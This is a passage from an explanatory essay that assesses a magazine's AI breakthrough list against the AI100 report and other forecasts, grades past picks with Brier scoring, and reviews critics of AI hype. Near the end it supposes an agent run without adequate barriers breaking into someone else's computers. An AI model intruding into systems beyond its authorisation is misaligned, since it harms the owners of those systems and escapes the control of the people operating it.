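The overlap with AI100's conclusions suggests that the magazine's choices were not eccentric, though the AI100 panel had more hindsight and presumably followed much of the same news. AI100's conclusions don't directly cover humanoid data, world models or agent orchestration. That makes sense, because a five-year review mostly looks back, while magazine editors also want to tell readers what may come next.

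Investment looks like the clearest omission from the magazine's list in this comparison. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) quotes the panel's judgment that AI "is not yet paying its way" and notes that Nvidia alone accounted for over 15% of US stock market gains in 2025. If investors lost patience, most of the ten entries would be affected.

Experts make mistakes too. AI100's panel chair, Michael Wooldridge, gave a talk in November on why the field's insiders had underestimated in 2021 how far scaling the transformer would go. The new report's claim that scaling is meeting limits may also need qualifying, since OpenAI's progress in pretraining sped up in 2026.

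InfoQ's *AI, ML and Data Engineering Trends Report* (2026) is closer to the magazine's list in method. It combines the opinions of InfoQ's editors and outside guests and looks 12 months ahead. But InfoQ writes for software professionals, so its topics include coding agents and two technical standards, Model Context Protocol (for connecting models to tools) and Agent2Agent (for communication between agents).

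### How the magazine's earlier picks turned out

In January 2026 a presenter on the American radio network NPR asked Amy Nordrum about three of the magazine's breakthrough technologies for 2025 (WEMU, *Will these tech trends take off in 2026?*). Nordrum said that the Vera Rubin Observatory had opened as planned and photographed millions of galaxies, and that robotaxis had expanded to more cities, but that pills to reduce the methane in cows' burps had suffered a setback after farmers raised safety concerns. The presenter called this "2 out of 3", and Nordrum accepted the score.

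Three picks out of ten are a small sample, and the presenter chose them. Other 2025 picks also had mixed results. In June 2025, US regulators approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, for preventing HIV. Stegra, a Swedish company that hoped to start making low-carbon steel in 2026, was seeking about €1 billion in extra funding by late 2025.

Nordrum mentioned an older successful pick, cheap military drones, in Science Friday's *The Breakthrough Technologies To Watch In 2025* (2025). Drones have certainly changed warfare, but they were already doing so in Ukraine when the magazine picked them for 2023, so the choice shows good judgment about importance more than foresight.

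The magazine grades its AI forecasts separately from this list. In *What's next for AI in 2026*, published that January, its reporters counted four hits and one partial hit among the five trends they had picked a year earlier. The hits were world models, reasoning models, AI for science, and closer ties between AI companies and national security. The partial hit was serious competition for Nvidia, whose lead still looked secure. That is a good record, but the reporters graded their own predictions, and some were easy to get right. For example, they counted world models as a hit because the technology kept improving.

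The same article made five predictions for 2026, and at least two have come true. More Silicon Valley products now use Chinese models, and LLMs have made important discoveries, such as the autumn's mathematical proofs. Two others, more legal fights and another struggle over US regulation, were safer predictions. The fifth was that chatbots would change how people shop.

### Why "matters" is hard to score

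A proper forecast includes an event, a date and a probability. One common way to grade it is the **Brier score**, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Erdil's 20% forecast will score 0.04 if there is no such explosion before 2029 and 0.64 if there is. The list's claim that world models matter can't be scored because it doesn't include an event that could fail to happen.

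Even specific forecasts leave some room for argument. Benaich also grades his predictions every year, and he counts DeepSeek R1 as fulfilling his forecast that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1. Others would say R1 roughly matched o1. Benaich thinks robotics is nearing a breakthrough, and he has a financial interest in the subject because he invests in robotics and world-model companies.

Scoring only the entries would not account for omitted subjects. If all ten picks proved important but 20 equally important subjects were omitted, the list would have a perfect hit rate but would have included only a third of what mattered.

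When a question has a right answer, a group can judge it more accurately than one person. Suppose each of 15 reporters has a 60% chance of correctly judging whether a technology will be in wide use within a year. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. But colleagues read the same news and talk to one another, so they make some of the same mistakes and the benefit is smaller.

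A newsroom vote also measures something other than importance. Nordrum told Science Friday that staff vote on the breakthrough list to see what they are "most interested in", and that the editors want a range of fields and some topics that will be new to readers. Those are sensible aims for a magazine. They also mean that an important subject can lose its place because a similar one is already on the list. (Nordrum's account of the AI list to TechTarget describes discussion but doesn't mention a vote.)

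### Criticism of AI hype

The magazine itself published the harshest criticism of this kind of coverage, an essay titled *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, on 22 September. It was written by Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender. In the Japanese edition, *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that AI companies exaggerated their results in mathematics and computer security and that the media repeated the companies' language. They say that experts found the mathematics less original than it seemed, and that the hacking incidents were failures of security practice.

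The criticism of the mathematics now looks weak. Smith (2026), in *AIhub monthly digest*, reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a mostly AI-generated proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Several of the autumn's other major proofs have versions that a computer can check. Gebru and Bender have a stronger case on originality, because the Yang–Mills committee complained about missing credit.

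Outside tests confirmed many of Anthropic's security claims about Mythos, but the maintainers of curl rejected more than half of the reports they received.

Gebru and Bender also argue that terms such as "rogue model" shift responsibility from companies to their products. Their point holds however capable the models are. If a company runs an agent without adequate barriers and the agent breaks into someone else's computers, the company is responsible, and the barriers matter more when the agent is more powerful.

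Bender (2026) raised a more basic objection in January, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. The magazine's list does compare very different things, from robot training data to a protest movement. Still, nearly all the technical entries involve neural networks that learn from large amounts of data, so the term has some meaning.

A third critic, Ben Green of the University of Michigan, would object even if every company claim were accurate. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) argues that hype does harm by concentrating power in the AI industry and leaving the public with little control over the technology. He therefore recommends organized opposition over better technical education. On this view, a list that MIT Technology Review promoted as an "essential guide" could make AI's spread seem inevitable. But one of the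 list's ten items was about people who reject that inevitability, and the voters who turned down data centers in November were doing much of what Green recommends.
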